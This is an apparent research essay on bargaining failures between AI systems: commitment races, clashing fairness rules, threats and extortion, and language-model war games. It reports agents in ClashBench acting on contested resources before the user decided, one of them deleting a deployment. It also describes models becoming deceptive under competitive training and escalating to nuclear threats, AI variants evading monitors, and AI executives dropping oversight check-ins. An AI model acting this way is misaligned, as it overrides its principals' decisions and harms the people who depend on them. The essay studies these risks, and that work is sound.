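But suppose B knows that A has made the softer commitment. A would rather accept anything above 30 than fight, so B can demand almost 70 and refuse to back down. A then gets little more than 30, when it could have had 50 if both had stayed flexible. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI that foresees this may stick to its unconditional demand. Both AIs can foresee it, so both may stick to their unconditional demands.

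A could instead promise to back down only for a rival that also backs down. That would protect A from exploitation, but a clash with a rival that never backs down would still end in war. Two AIs that both make this promise must still agree on a compromise. If A's fallback is a 55/45 split and B's is 45/55, they have a new version of the same dispute.

All of this depends on how hard a commitment is to break. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) models bargainers who can concede if they accept a penalty, and in the model those who are familiar with each other agree immediately. The danger is greatest when an agent cannot break its commitment at all, and software may make such commitments easier to create.

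### Two sincere ideas of fairness

Each AI in the last example wanted more than half, but two AIs can also clash when each demands only what it considers fair. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize, and neither gets anything if they disagree. A gets the share *x* and values it at *x*, so it values every extra bit equally. B gets the rest and values it at √(1 − *x*), so it values the first bits more than later ones.

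*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out two standard rules for choosing a deal. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Under the Nash rule, the deal maximises *x* × √(1 − *x*), so *x* = 2/3. A gets 66.7% of the prize and B gets 33.3%.

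The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the best it could hope for, which here is the whole prize, worth 1 to each. So *x* = √(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.618. A gets 61.8% of the prize and B gets 38.2%.

If A follows the Nash rule and B follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A demands 66.7% and B demands 38.2%. The demands add up to 104.9%. If both are binding, A and B get nothing, because they disagreed about less than a twentieth of the prize. (If they swapped rules, their demands would add up to only 95.1%. The clash happens because each holds the rule that favours it.)

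There is a serious case for both rules, since each treats the parties alike, wastes nothing and doesn't depend on the scale on which each party measures its utility. But they differ on whether options that neither side takes should affect the split. If a new law forbids B to hold more than half the prize, the Nash split stays the same, because B was already getting less than that. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B's share falls from 38.2% to 26.8%, because the split depends on the most B could get. However, that rule guarantees, as the Nash rule does not, that a side never loses out when better deals become available to it and the most the other side could get stays the same. It isn't obvious that a smarter agent would know which property to prefer.

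Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example with the same two rules. Two AIs think about game theory for a while, then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other regards any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as bullying. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war, though each only meant to protect itself.

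Torges argues that trying to agree on a rule first would only move the disagreement to the choice of rule, because any rule will favour one side. Torges also cites evidence that people's sense of an acceptable offer depends on where they grew up. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Western university students offered 42–48% on average in most studies, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. AI systems trained separately by different developers could differ in a similar way.

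### Learning agents with different norms

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested this with small learning agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. *Normative disagreement* is their term for disagreement over which principle should decide between mutually beneficial deals. In one of their games, two players each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. The best deal depends on which of three reasonable principles the players apply. Bach gives the highest total payoff, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most, and a shared coin toss between the two, worth 3 and 1.5 on average, gives the highest product of the payoffs.

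The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the pairs typically cooperated. In games with several ways to share the gains, they did slightly worse when they had learned the same principle and much worse when they had learned different ones.

The clearest numbers come from a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only together, which benefits one agent more than the other. Each agent either maximised the total payoff or also took inequality into account. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 means that the outcome was the best possible by one of these two principles. Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that also took inequality into account scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 with the roles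 swapped.

Some agents mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it. This mistake probably also explains the lopsided result. A disadvantaged player that cares about inequality takes extra coins as compensation and is punished by its partner, whereas one that cares only about the total doesn't take them and so isn't punished.

Stastny and colleagues then built flexible agents that could follow either principle. They switched principles if their partner seemed to be following the other one, and punished only behaviour that fitted neither. Making one agent in the worst pair flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent. But flexibility has the same weakness as the promise to back down. A flexible agent ends up following the principle of any partner that never switches, so a principal who expects flexible opponents has a reason to deploy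 a stubborn agent.

The experiment was small, with only two principles for the agents to disagree about, both chosen by the researchers, and the agents knew each other's rewards exactly. Nobody appears to have replicated it directly, but later tests of language models found related problems. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models played six games in which they announced their moves before making them. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as not binding, which created payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The models disagreed about what an announcement means rather than about what is fair, but as in the earlier experiment, each brought its own norm to the game.

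*GT-HarmBench* (2026) put language models in high-stakes versions of classic games. Battle of the Sexes, another name for the concert game, tied with the Prisoner's Dilemma for the worst results. That fits the theory, though the models may instead have done badly because they couldn't guess each other's choices.

### Why don't people do this more often?

One objection to the commitment races argument is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare in human society. Some experimental evidence also supports optimism. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of students divided 12 euros. In one version, both players first irrevocably committed to a minimum share, without seeing the other's choice. If their demands clashed, one player got 2 euros and the other got nothing. The students played sixteen rounds, each with a new partner.

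By the end, nearly all of them demanded 5 or 6 euros, and clashes had almost disappeared. In the last round, agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in an ordinary ultimatum game without commitments. The students converged on an equal 6/6 split, although a 7/5 split was also plausibly fair because it gave both players the same gain over what they would get from a clash.

This is evidence that the power to commit need not lead to disaster. But the students were dividing cash, which has an obvious midpoint, and they improved with practice, where each mistake cost them a few euros. Two AIs that bind themselves before they first meet won't have practised with each other, although their developers could give them practice during training.

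Kokotajlo replies to this objection mostly with argument. An AI might be able to alter its own code and so make a vow more extreme than any human could keep, and others might find the vow easier to believe. Some AIs may be too powerful to retaliate against. Reputation may also restrain AIs less, because they may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. His one appeal to experience is that people do sometimes fight ruinous wars, especially where no authority keeps order, and he adds that AI ought to do better than people.

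### Would such a rash AI be competent?

Another objection is that an AI persuaded to "commit now, before the others do" would also accept other bad arguments for haste, and would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo's reply, that he hopes so but wouldn't count on it, is weak. The 60/60 example gives a better one, though it is also only an argument. Locking in can be the best bet for an agent that reasons perfectly well, so it doesn't show general incompetence.

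Some evidence also suggests that useful agents can be hasty in a conflict. *ClashBench* (2026) tested AI agents whose tasks required a resource that something else was already using. In the default condition, when agents reported the conflict to their user, they interfered before the user had decided in 65.6% of cases, and stopped and left the decision to the user in only 19.4%. One agent treated an occupied location for deploying software as a mess to clean up and deleted what was there. These agents were not bargaining with a rival, so the result is not evidence of a commitment race.

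In *GT-HarmBench*, both models cooperated in 77% of the Chicken scenarios, compared with 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, apparently because a crash would have been catastrophic. Current models therefore seem to respond to the danger of a crash when they can see it. In a commitment race, however, a side can't see its rival's commitment when deciding whether to make its own.

### Could superintelligent AIs solve it?

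Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much smarter than people, might find a way out. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argues that such an AI faces no real time pressure, because it can think for as long as it likes if it doesn't look at the other side's commitment first. Each side could then settle on a moderate demand, with a penalty that grows with the size of any clash.

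In the post's example, both sides demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, which is much better than a war. Under this rule, the waste is three times the amount by which the two demands together exceed the whole pie. The clash between the two ideas of fairness would waste about 15% of the prize. But two demands for 60% would leave each side with 20%, less than the 30 racks each could expect from fighting over the data centre, so the scheme helps only if the demands are nearly compatible.

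The author soon had doubts about the solution. On 13 April he put the chance that it works at 75%, since an AI might find it hard to avoid imagining what its rival would do. On 16 April he reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An AI could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rival that had bound itself without knowing about the exception. This seems to have no downside, because a rival that doesn't know about the exception can't be taking advantage of it. But if AIs add such exceptions, blind early commitment becomes advantageous again, and AIs again race to commit first. The author still thought the solution might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

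The broader hope that smart agents will avoid catastrophic conflict doesn't depend on this scheme. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects them to avoid it for the most part, but finds several common arguments for that view unconvincing and overconfident. Even if a solution exists, it may come too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that early AI systems, or the people who direct them, might hastily make crude commitments that their more capable successors cannot undo. This worry also rests on argument, since no one has yet observed an AI's commitments forcing its successors into a war.

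## Why can an AI with good values be threatened?

An agent can bind itself to hurting someone, just as it can bind itself to demanding a share. Suppose an extortionist's AI threatens to jam the hospital network's computers for a week unless the network's AI pays $100,000. Jamming them would cost the extortionist $10,000 and gain it nothing. The hospital network would pay up to $500,000 to avoid the harm, mostly because delayed treatment would hurt patients. Its AI has exactly the values its makers intended, and those values give it a reason to pay.

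### Threats, warnings and offers

A *threat* is an announcement that one will harm another party, at some loss to oneself, unless that party concedes. Schelling considers this loss distinctive because the threatener says it will do something it would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In their example, Alice announces that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. She has no other reason to run the advertisements.

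A warning describes harm that would come anyway. An AI is giving a warning if it tells the hospital that criminals have found a hole in the hospital's software, or that it will sue over an unpaid bill large enough to be worth suing over. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that the difference between a threat and a warning matters even when the speaker is lying, because a believable bluff to do harm is likely to be a different and greater wrong than a false warning about some other danger.

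An AI that offers to repair the hospital's software for $100,000 isn't threatening it either. If the hospital declines, it is where it would have been without the offer. The same is true if the AI refuses to do the repair for less.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that threats and offers can have the same logical form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. We can tell them apart by comparing the outcome the listener likes less with a *baseline*, the listener's situation without the proposal. Refusing the robber leaves the listener worse off than if they had never met, but refusing the drug company doesn't.

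### Worse off than what?

The test works only if the parties agree on the baseline. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick described it as the normal or expected course of events. But a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they expected, even though he has made a worse offer rather than a threat. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that Harry Frankfurt therefore proposed a "subtraction baseline", which compares the proposal with what would happen without the proposer's contribution.

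Nozick described a harder case, in which a slave owner who regularly beats a slave offers to skip today's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because a slave who refuses gets only the usual beating, but it is a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick would judge the proposal against whichever of these two baselines the slave prefers. Michael Gorr would let the listener's preferences decide in every case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an electricity company would then be threatening any customer who would like free power. Alan Wertheimer asks whether the proposal would leave the listener worse off than the listener ought to be, which often means asking whose rights are at stake.

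Two AIs could disagree in good faith about whether a demand is a threat. Suppose the flood-warning agency has sent the hospital network free forecasts for years, and its AI now says it will stop unless it gets ten racks of processors. The hospital's AI might call this a threat because it has come to rely on the forecasts, while the agency's AI might call it a refusal to keep giving them away.

The 100 racks in the data centre raise the same difficulty. An AI that locks in a demand for 60 racks will fight if the other side refuses, and a fight is worth 30 racks to each side. If the two would otherwise have split the racks evenly, the fight leaves the other side 20 racks worse off, so the demand is a threat. If they would otherwise have fought, the demand makes nobody worse off and is just hard bargaining. A policy of refusing threats but accepting trades therefore depends on determining what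 would have happened without the demand.

Asking whether the speaker would lose anything by causing the harm helps distinguish threats from warnings, but a clever threatener can get around this test. The extortionist could place a bet that pays out if the hospital's computers fail. It would then profit from jamming them whatever the hospital did, and could truthfully call its message a warning.

### The threatener's calculation

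If the extortionist thinks the hospital will pay with probability *p*, and it will carry out the threat if the hospital refuses, then in thousands of dollars it expects

100*p* − 10(1 − *p*).

This is above zero when *p* exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. In general, a threat pays when the chance of concession exceeds *c*/(*D* + *c*), where *D* is the value of the demand and *c* is the cost of carrying out the threat. This assumes that making the threat costs nothing and that nobody retaliates. If punishment by the police or a loss of reputation raised the extortionist's cost to $100,000, the threat would pay only if the chance of concession exceeded 50%.

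The formula doesn't include the $500,000 of harm to the hospital. If the harm were ten times as large, the extortionist would still need only a 9% chance of being paid. The harm matters to the extortionist only because a frightened target is more likely to pay, which is a reason to choose the most harmful act it can carry out for $10,000. If the chance of payment is 20%, the extortionist gains $12,000 on average and the hospital loses $420,000, mostly from the four cases out of five where it refuses and the attack goes ahead.

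Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, represents threats as a game in which the victim complies or resists and the threatener then accepts this or punishes. With the hospital's numbers, in thousands of dollars and with the hospital's result first, the game looks like this:

| | Extortionist accepts | Extortionist punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital complies** | −100, 100 | −600, 90 |
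| **Hospital resists** | 0, 0 | −500, −10 |

Whatever the hospital does, the extortionist is $10,000 better off if it doesn't punish, so a hospital that expects the extortionist to choose sensibly when the time comes will resist. Ellsberg calls this a built-in implausibility of threats and lists four ways around it. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational. Software may make it easier for the threatener to bind itself, as it may with other commitments.

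### Why threateners carry out threats

The hospital's computers go down only if one side misjudges the other. An extortionist that knew the hospital would refuse wouldn't commit itself to carrying out the threat, and a hospital that knew the extortionist was committed would pay.

Refusing costs the hospital $500,000 if the threat is real, and paying costs $100,000, so the hospital should pay if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 20%. Suppose the extortionist has seen many hospitals pay and puts the chance of payment at 50%, so it commits itself to carrying out the threat and sends the message. The hospital has seen many bluffs and puts the chance that the threat is real at 15%, so it refuses. Both made reasonable decisions given what they had seen, but they lose $510,000 between them.

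Greater power doesn't necessarily make threats more successful. Sechser (2018) argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that militarily stronger states make riskier demands, which fail more often, and that they ask for less when they believe their target is determined. Suppose an extortionist with a more damaging attack has a 60% chance of getting $100,000 and a 30% chance of getting $300,000. The smaller demand brings in $60,000 on average and the larger one $90,000, so the extortionist makes the larger demand, even though it fails 70% of the time.

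Schelling noticed that a threatener can also make a threat milder by leaving the harm to chance. Avoiding a 30% risk of the attack is worth $150,000 to the hospital, so it would still pay $100,000 if it fully believed the risk was real. If it only half believed this, avoiding the risk would be worth just $75,000, and it would refuse. Doubt about whether threats are real therefore gives threateners a reason to return to harsher ones.

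### What language models do in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues ran an early test of AI escalation in 2024. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they set up eight imaginary nations, all run by the same language model, and tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied threats more directly. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

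Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents eased off on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%, and held firm or escalated after the other 208. Easing off meant only using less force, so the 27% isn't comparable to the success rate the hospital's extortionist needs, which is a third as high. The list of actions included eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the 27% mostly reflects how opponents responded to that one model. To tell whether the threats had any effect, we would also need to know how often opponents eased off when nobody had threatened them.

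In one game, Gemini misjudged a threat from GPT-5.2, which had repeatedly done less than it announced. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff in its private forecast. GPT-5.2 then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which the game's rule for random accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini's prediction was reasonable given its opponent's record, but GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it was about to lose for good. In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

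The rules also gave the models reasons not to back down. Territory shifted towards whichever side escalated more, and in several scenarios the leaders were told that showing weakness would be disastrous, so refusing to concede may simply have been good play. The models couldn't bind themselves to anything, so the games tested how they respond to statements the speaker could take back, not to irrevocable threats.

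In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested models without an opponent. They asked eight models to recommend one of five actions in 76 crisis scenarios written by experts, varying which real country was seeking advice. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of answers recommended a nuclear threat, but under 2% recommended using a nuclear weapon. In Payne's simulation, 95% of games included tactical nuclear use, but that figure counts every game with at least one such strike by either side, while the benchmark's figures count individual answers.

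The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An opponent would find it hard to judge whether such an adviser's threats were real. But these were single multiple-choice questions, and no human experts answered them for comparison, so the results don't show whether the models are more likely to make threats than people are.

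Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models are evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave in a crisis. This limitation matters less for predicting how AI systems will treat each other. But they also suspect that the models' training data makes them escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy emphasize threats and resolve, much less has been written about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use their weapons. If they are right, different training data could change the results considerably. A model that makes threats when playing the president of an imaginary superpower also might not do so when handling a hospital's accounts.

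### What good values change

An AI with good values can be threatened because anyone who cares about something can be threatened with its loss. The extortionist's calculation may be the same whatever the AI values, but those values determine what is harmed if the AI refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat. An AI that cares only about its bank balance would lose money, whereas if the AI cares about patients, the extortionist would hurt the patients.

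If an AI cares strongly about suffering, a threatener can threaten it with especially harmful acts. The threatener can destroy only the good things that already exist, but it can keep creating new suffering for as long as its resources last. Some philosophers think software could suffer, and if so, a threatener might produce enormous amounts of suffering just by running programs.

A powerful AI is also a more rewarding target because it has more to give. If the extortionist could demand $10 million at the same cost to itself, the chance of success it needed would fall from 9% to 0.1%. The threatened harm would have to be large enough for the AI to consider paying that much, which again gives the extortionist a reason to choose the worst threats.

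An AI with good values could make the world worse than if nobody had built it. An AI that is indifferent to suffering has no reason of its own to use resources to create it. Once another AI exists that would give up a great deal to prevent suffering, the indifferent AI can bargain by threatening to cause it. If the threat is binding and the caring AI refuses, the indifferent AI creates suffering that neither wanted and that would otherwise not have existed. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk and others who study risks of astronomical suffering stress this possibility because carrying out such a threat could be far worse than destroying everything the caring AI was built to protect.

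A caring AI could still do more good than harm on average, since it might prevent a great deal of suffering unrelated to threats and might be good at stopping extortionists. Humans also care about suffering and can already be threatened, so the added danger depends on how much more an AI could concede and how much more harm its opponents could do. The hospital network could make its AI harder to threaten by making it care less about patients, but the AI would then look after them less well.

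## Could a different choice of values prevent these conflicts after all?

The claim is that no values a developer could choose for its AI would always keep the AI out of harmful conflict. A single exception would refute this claim, and several candidates come close.

### Values that everyone shares

Conflicts of interest disappear if every powerful AI has the same impartial values, such as wanting the 100 racks to go wherever they would save the most lives. But one developer can't give every AI these values. An impartial hospital AI may still face an agency AI that wants the racks for forecasts, regardless of how many people die as a result. If the hospital's AI thinks using the racks for drugs would save more people, it has as much reason to want them as a selfish AI would.

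Even if every developer used the same wording, that wouldn't be enough either if the wording refers to each AI's own principal. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs that faithfully adopt human intentions also adopt the conflicts between those intentions.

In a small real-world case, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running on the company's AI model, Claude, did both the buying and the selling in a classified-ads marketplace for staff in its San Francisco office for one week. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the 69 employees had $100 each and that stronger models negotiated better prices. The people with weaker agents did not realize they were losing out. This was ordinary haggling, not destructive conflict, but buyers and sellers still had opposed interests even though one company had trained the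 agents on both sides.

### One AI, or an AI that nothing can hurt

A single AI far more powerful than everyone else would have nobody to fight. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers such an AI and concludes that it needn't worry about how others treat it. This is true whether the AI wants to cure malaria or make paperclips, so the peace comes from its power, not its values. That peace might not last, since an AI that dominates the solar system could still expect to meet equals elsewhere.

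Such a peace can also be bad for everyone else. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees a weak party only its disagreement point (what it gets if there is no deal), which a much stronger party can push down. The two can reach a peaceful deal that wastes nothing but leaves the weaker party worse off than if they had never met.

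An AI that cared about nothing that others could harm would be safe from threats, but it would have no reason to look after the hospital's patients. Narrower concerns help only a little, because nearly every goal depends on something that others can take away. For example, an AI that cares only about proving theorems can still be threatened with the loss of its processors.

An AI that hated fighting more than anything else would come closer to refuting the claim. It would hand the racks to anyone who threatened to fight for them, and the hospital would soon have none. But even surrendering everything wouldn't always prevent a fight, because two rivals could each threaten to attack unless given all 100 racks, and the AI couldn't satisfy both.

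### How much would caring about the other side help?

A more useful AI would care about the other side's welfare as well as its own principal's. Suppose A values each rack that B gets at *w* times a rack of its own. A fight leaves each side with 30 racks on average, so it is worth 30 + 30*w* to A. A deal that gives A *x* racks is worth *x* + *w*(100 − *x*). For any *w* below 1, A prefers the deal whenever

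*x* > (30 − 70*w*) / (1 − *w*).

If A doesn't care about B, this gives the same 30 racks as before. If *w* is 0.2, A accepts anything above 20 racks. If B cares about A equally, the bargaining range widens from 30–70 to 20–80. Once *w* passes 3/7, A would rather give B everything than fight.

The AIs still disagree about the split, however, because each prefers a rack for itself as long as *w* is below 1. They can therefore still lock in clashing demands. In the earlier example, where each could lock in a demand for 60 racks, a purely selfish AI gained by doing so if it put the chance that its rival had already locked in below 50%. If both AIs care, the threshold falls to

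(1 − *w*) / (2 + 2*w*),

which is 33% when *w* is 0.2 and under 3% when *w* is 0.9. So mutual care shrinks the danger a great deal, but only complete impartiality removes it. If just one side cares, the other can exploit it. A selfish B that knows A will accept 20 racks can demand almost 80.

Mohseni asks how much an AI would have to care about humans for them to stay better off than they were before AI. In the model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. The AI's *alignment*, α, is the weight from 0 to 1 it gives to human welfare, with the remaining weight on a goal of its own. Its *independence* is the fraction of its productivity it would keep without human labour and institutions. Its *bargaining power* represents advantages such as patience and speed. Its *capability*, κ, is how much of its own goal it can produce per unit of resources.

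An AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only in return for what they contribute. If it is 80% independent, their cooperation accounts for 20% of its potential output, so it won't willingly leave them more than 20% of the resources. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans need a third of the resources to be as well off as before, so trade alone can't protect them once the AI is more than two-thirds independent. If the AI's bargaining power also grows as it becomes more independent, trade stops protecting them when the AI is only about one-third independent.

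Once the AI is fully independent, humans have to rely on its care, at least if they can't impose serious costs on it. If it also has all the bargaining power, it leaves them better off than before only when α is greater than

κ / (κ + *m*),

where *m* is the rate at which humans benefit from extra resources at the point where they are exactly as well off as before. In the same example *m* is about 1.1, so α has to exceed 0.48 when κ is 1, 0.90 when κ is 10 and 0.989 when κ is 100. An α of 0.9 sounds benevolent, but an AI with that α and a κ of 100 gains at a rate of 10 from resources it keeps and at most 2.7 from resources it gives away. It would give humans no more than it had to.

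These numbers depend on the units in which Mohseni measures the two payoffs. The more general result is that the required α approaches 1 as capability grows, and it rests on a premise about insatiable goals. The premise is that the AI's use for extra resources grows without limit compared with what humans need. If technology lets people live well on less and less, the premise could be false. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions and found that 42% required an α of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability. None did when it didn't. (The 42% reflects the range of assumptions Mohseni chose, so it isn't a probability.)

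Those results concern whether humans end up worse off, which can happen without any costly conflict. Mohseni also gives an example of costly conflict in which a moderate amount of care makes things worse. Humans can halt an AI's development before it becomes independent. Both sides would often do better if the AI could bind itself to leave humans a decent share later, but it can't, so humans halt it for the same reason that a country may attack a rising rival. Such wasteful halts occurred in 65% of the cases Mohseni computed with an α of 0 and in 86% with an α of 0.8. They fell to 43% at 0.99 and disappeared just above 0.995.

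The rise to 86% occurs because humans have more to lose from letting the AI grow. At 0.8, they get all the resources while it is still weak, but later, when its capability is 50 times as high, its own goal outweighs its concern for them. This is one example with hand-picked numbers, but it shows that more care doesn't always mean less conflict.

When several AIs care about humans, their care also creates a new dispute over which of them should give. If one gives resources to humans, the others benefit without giving anything, so each would rather that another gave. Mohseni proves that, in equilibrium, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more about humans has already given everything it has.

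### Values that make peace harder

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines *spite* as a desire to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This includes wanting revenge or hating a particular group. In the formula for acceptable deals, a spiteful AI has a negative *w*. If both AIs have a *w* of −0.2, each insists on at least about 37 racks, and the bargaining range shrinks from 30–70 to 37–63. At −1, both accept only an exact 50/50 split, and below −1 no split is acceptable to both.

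A taste for risk has a similar effect. Suppose each AI values racks by the square of their number, so that 60 racks are worth 3,600 and 30 are worth 900. An even chance of winning 60 racks is then as good as 42 for certain, so the range of splits that both AIs would accept shrinks to 42–58. Unlike spiteful AIs, these AIs can avoid a fight by agreeing to a binding coin toss for all 100 racks, which they prefer to fighting for 60.

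Clifton describes *unforgiving* agents, which would rather punish forever than settle for less than they want. Two of them will fight if each wants 60 racks. They behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to commit.

Training can produce such values even if nobody wants them. Oesterheld's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a tournament in which players can sometimes secretly make an opponent lose 100 points without losing any themselves. Players have no reason to do this if the organisers pay them by the point, but if the organisers reward the highest rank, every player has a reason to do it, and even to give up a few points for the opportunity. Rewarding only the top ranks also favours players who take risks, because a small chance of first place can be worth more than a reliable score just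 below the top.

Oesterheld's fix is to split the entrants into two groups. Each entrant plays only against the other group and competes for rank only within its own, so it gains nothing from an opponent's loss. However, each entrant faces about half as many opponents, which makes the test less informative. He guesses that spite hardly matters in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points oneself, but that it could matter in more complex games.

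Evolutionary game theory gives the same result. In the usual model of evolution, strategies spread if their payoffs are above average. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes an alternative by Morgan and Steglitz, in which a strategy's growth depends on its own payoff minus some fraction β of its opponent's. Selection on absolute payoffs works against an act that lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and its victim's by 5. Under the alternative rule, the act scores −1 + 5β, so selection favours it whenever β is above 0.2.

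Some evidence suggests that competition can make language models behave worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. This is evidence that the models became dishonest towards their audience, but not that they wanted to harm rivals.

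Macé and colleagues list other ways an AI could become spiteful. A spiteful AI may do well in training because others believe its threats and give in. An AI that imitates people may copy their desire for revenge. An AI could also learn to punish any betrayal forever if its training partners never betray it, because it then never carries out the punishment and never learns how wasteful it is.

Their proposed remedies include scoring AIs on absolute performance and filtering vengeful examples out of the training data. They hope these changes would last even if alignment otherwise failed, since agents tend to protect their preferences, but they aren't confident that a developer can shape a misaligned AI's goals at all. They also admit that rivals might offer worse deals to an AI that seems less spiteful, but they expect this effect to be small because rivals may not be able to tell how spiteful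 an AI is. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since shifted its experiments from measuring such traits to understanding and steering how they emerge, according to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*.

Selection continues after training. In Mohseni's model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so a variant that leaves nothing for humans spreads unless its expected punishment is at least as large as the share that aligned variants leave for humans. Suppose aligned variants leave a third of their resources, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and confiscate half the resources of each one they catch. The expected punishment is then a quarter, which is less than a third, so the misaligned variants take over.

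### Wouldn't an aligned AI ask first?

An intent-aligned AI can try to avoid a conflict its principal wouldn't want by asking the principal first. Before the hospital's AI commits to demanding 60 racks, it can explain the risk and let the hospital decide. If this were enough, preventing conflict would need no research beyond ordinary alignment. Clifton argues that it isn't, but allows that alignment research may still be the better use of effort.

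Such an AI can start a conflict that its principal would have rejected on reflection only if it lacks some skill or misjudges what its principal wants. Consulting the principal must also fail to correct the mistake.

An AI can be excellent at medicine and still reason badly about commitments, or be unable to check what a rival has committed to. It may not know how many racks the hospital would give up to avoid a conflict, and it is even less likely to know how the hospital would, after reflection, want to think about fairness.

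Consultation can fail because events move too fast, or because the hospital gave up its power to intervene so that rivals would take its AI seriously. The hospital may also trust bad advice that its AI gives in good faith. And *ClashBench* found that some agents don't wait for their users to decide before interfering with a resource that is already in use.

Even if each AI consulted its principal perfectly, conflict could still happen, because the principals face the same bargaining problem as their AIs. If the hospital thinks the flood agency probably hasn't locked in a demand, it may approve the gamble, and the agency may do the same. Both AIs then have permission for the choice that leads to the fight.

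A related objection arose in a debate over AI researcher Andrew Critch's stories about disasters involving many AI systems. In one story, automated companies trade more and more with each other. Each company's board wishes the others would slow down, but tells its own AI chief executive to stop checking in because the check-ins slow the company down. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Critch blames a failure to bargain. Critics replied that it was ordinary misalignment, since a chief executive trying to serve its shareholders would warn them and put as much effort into securing oxygen as into building factories. They added that a handful of governments with honest AI advisers would have the motive and the power to force a slowdown.

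The critics seem right about the end of that story, because a single company's AI could have served its own shareholders better and didn't. But their objection doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a better-aligned AI would still defect because switching to cooperation would only make its principal worse off. It also doesn't apply to the two demands for 60 racks if each AI was right to think that its rival probably hadn't committed, since a better-aligned AI would have made the same demand.

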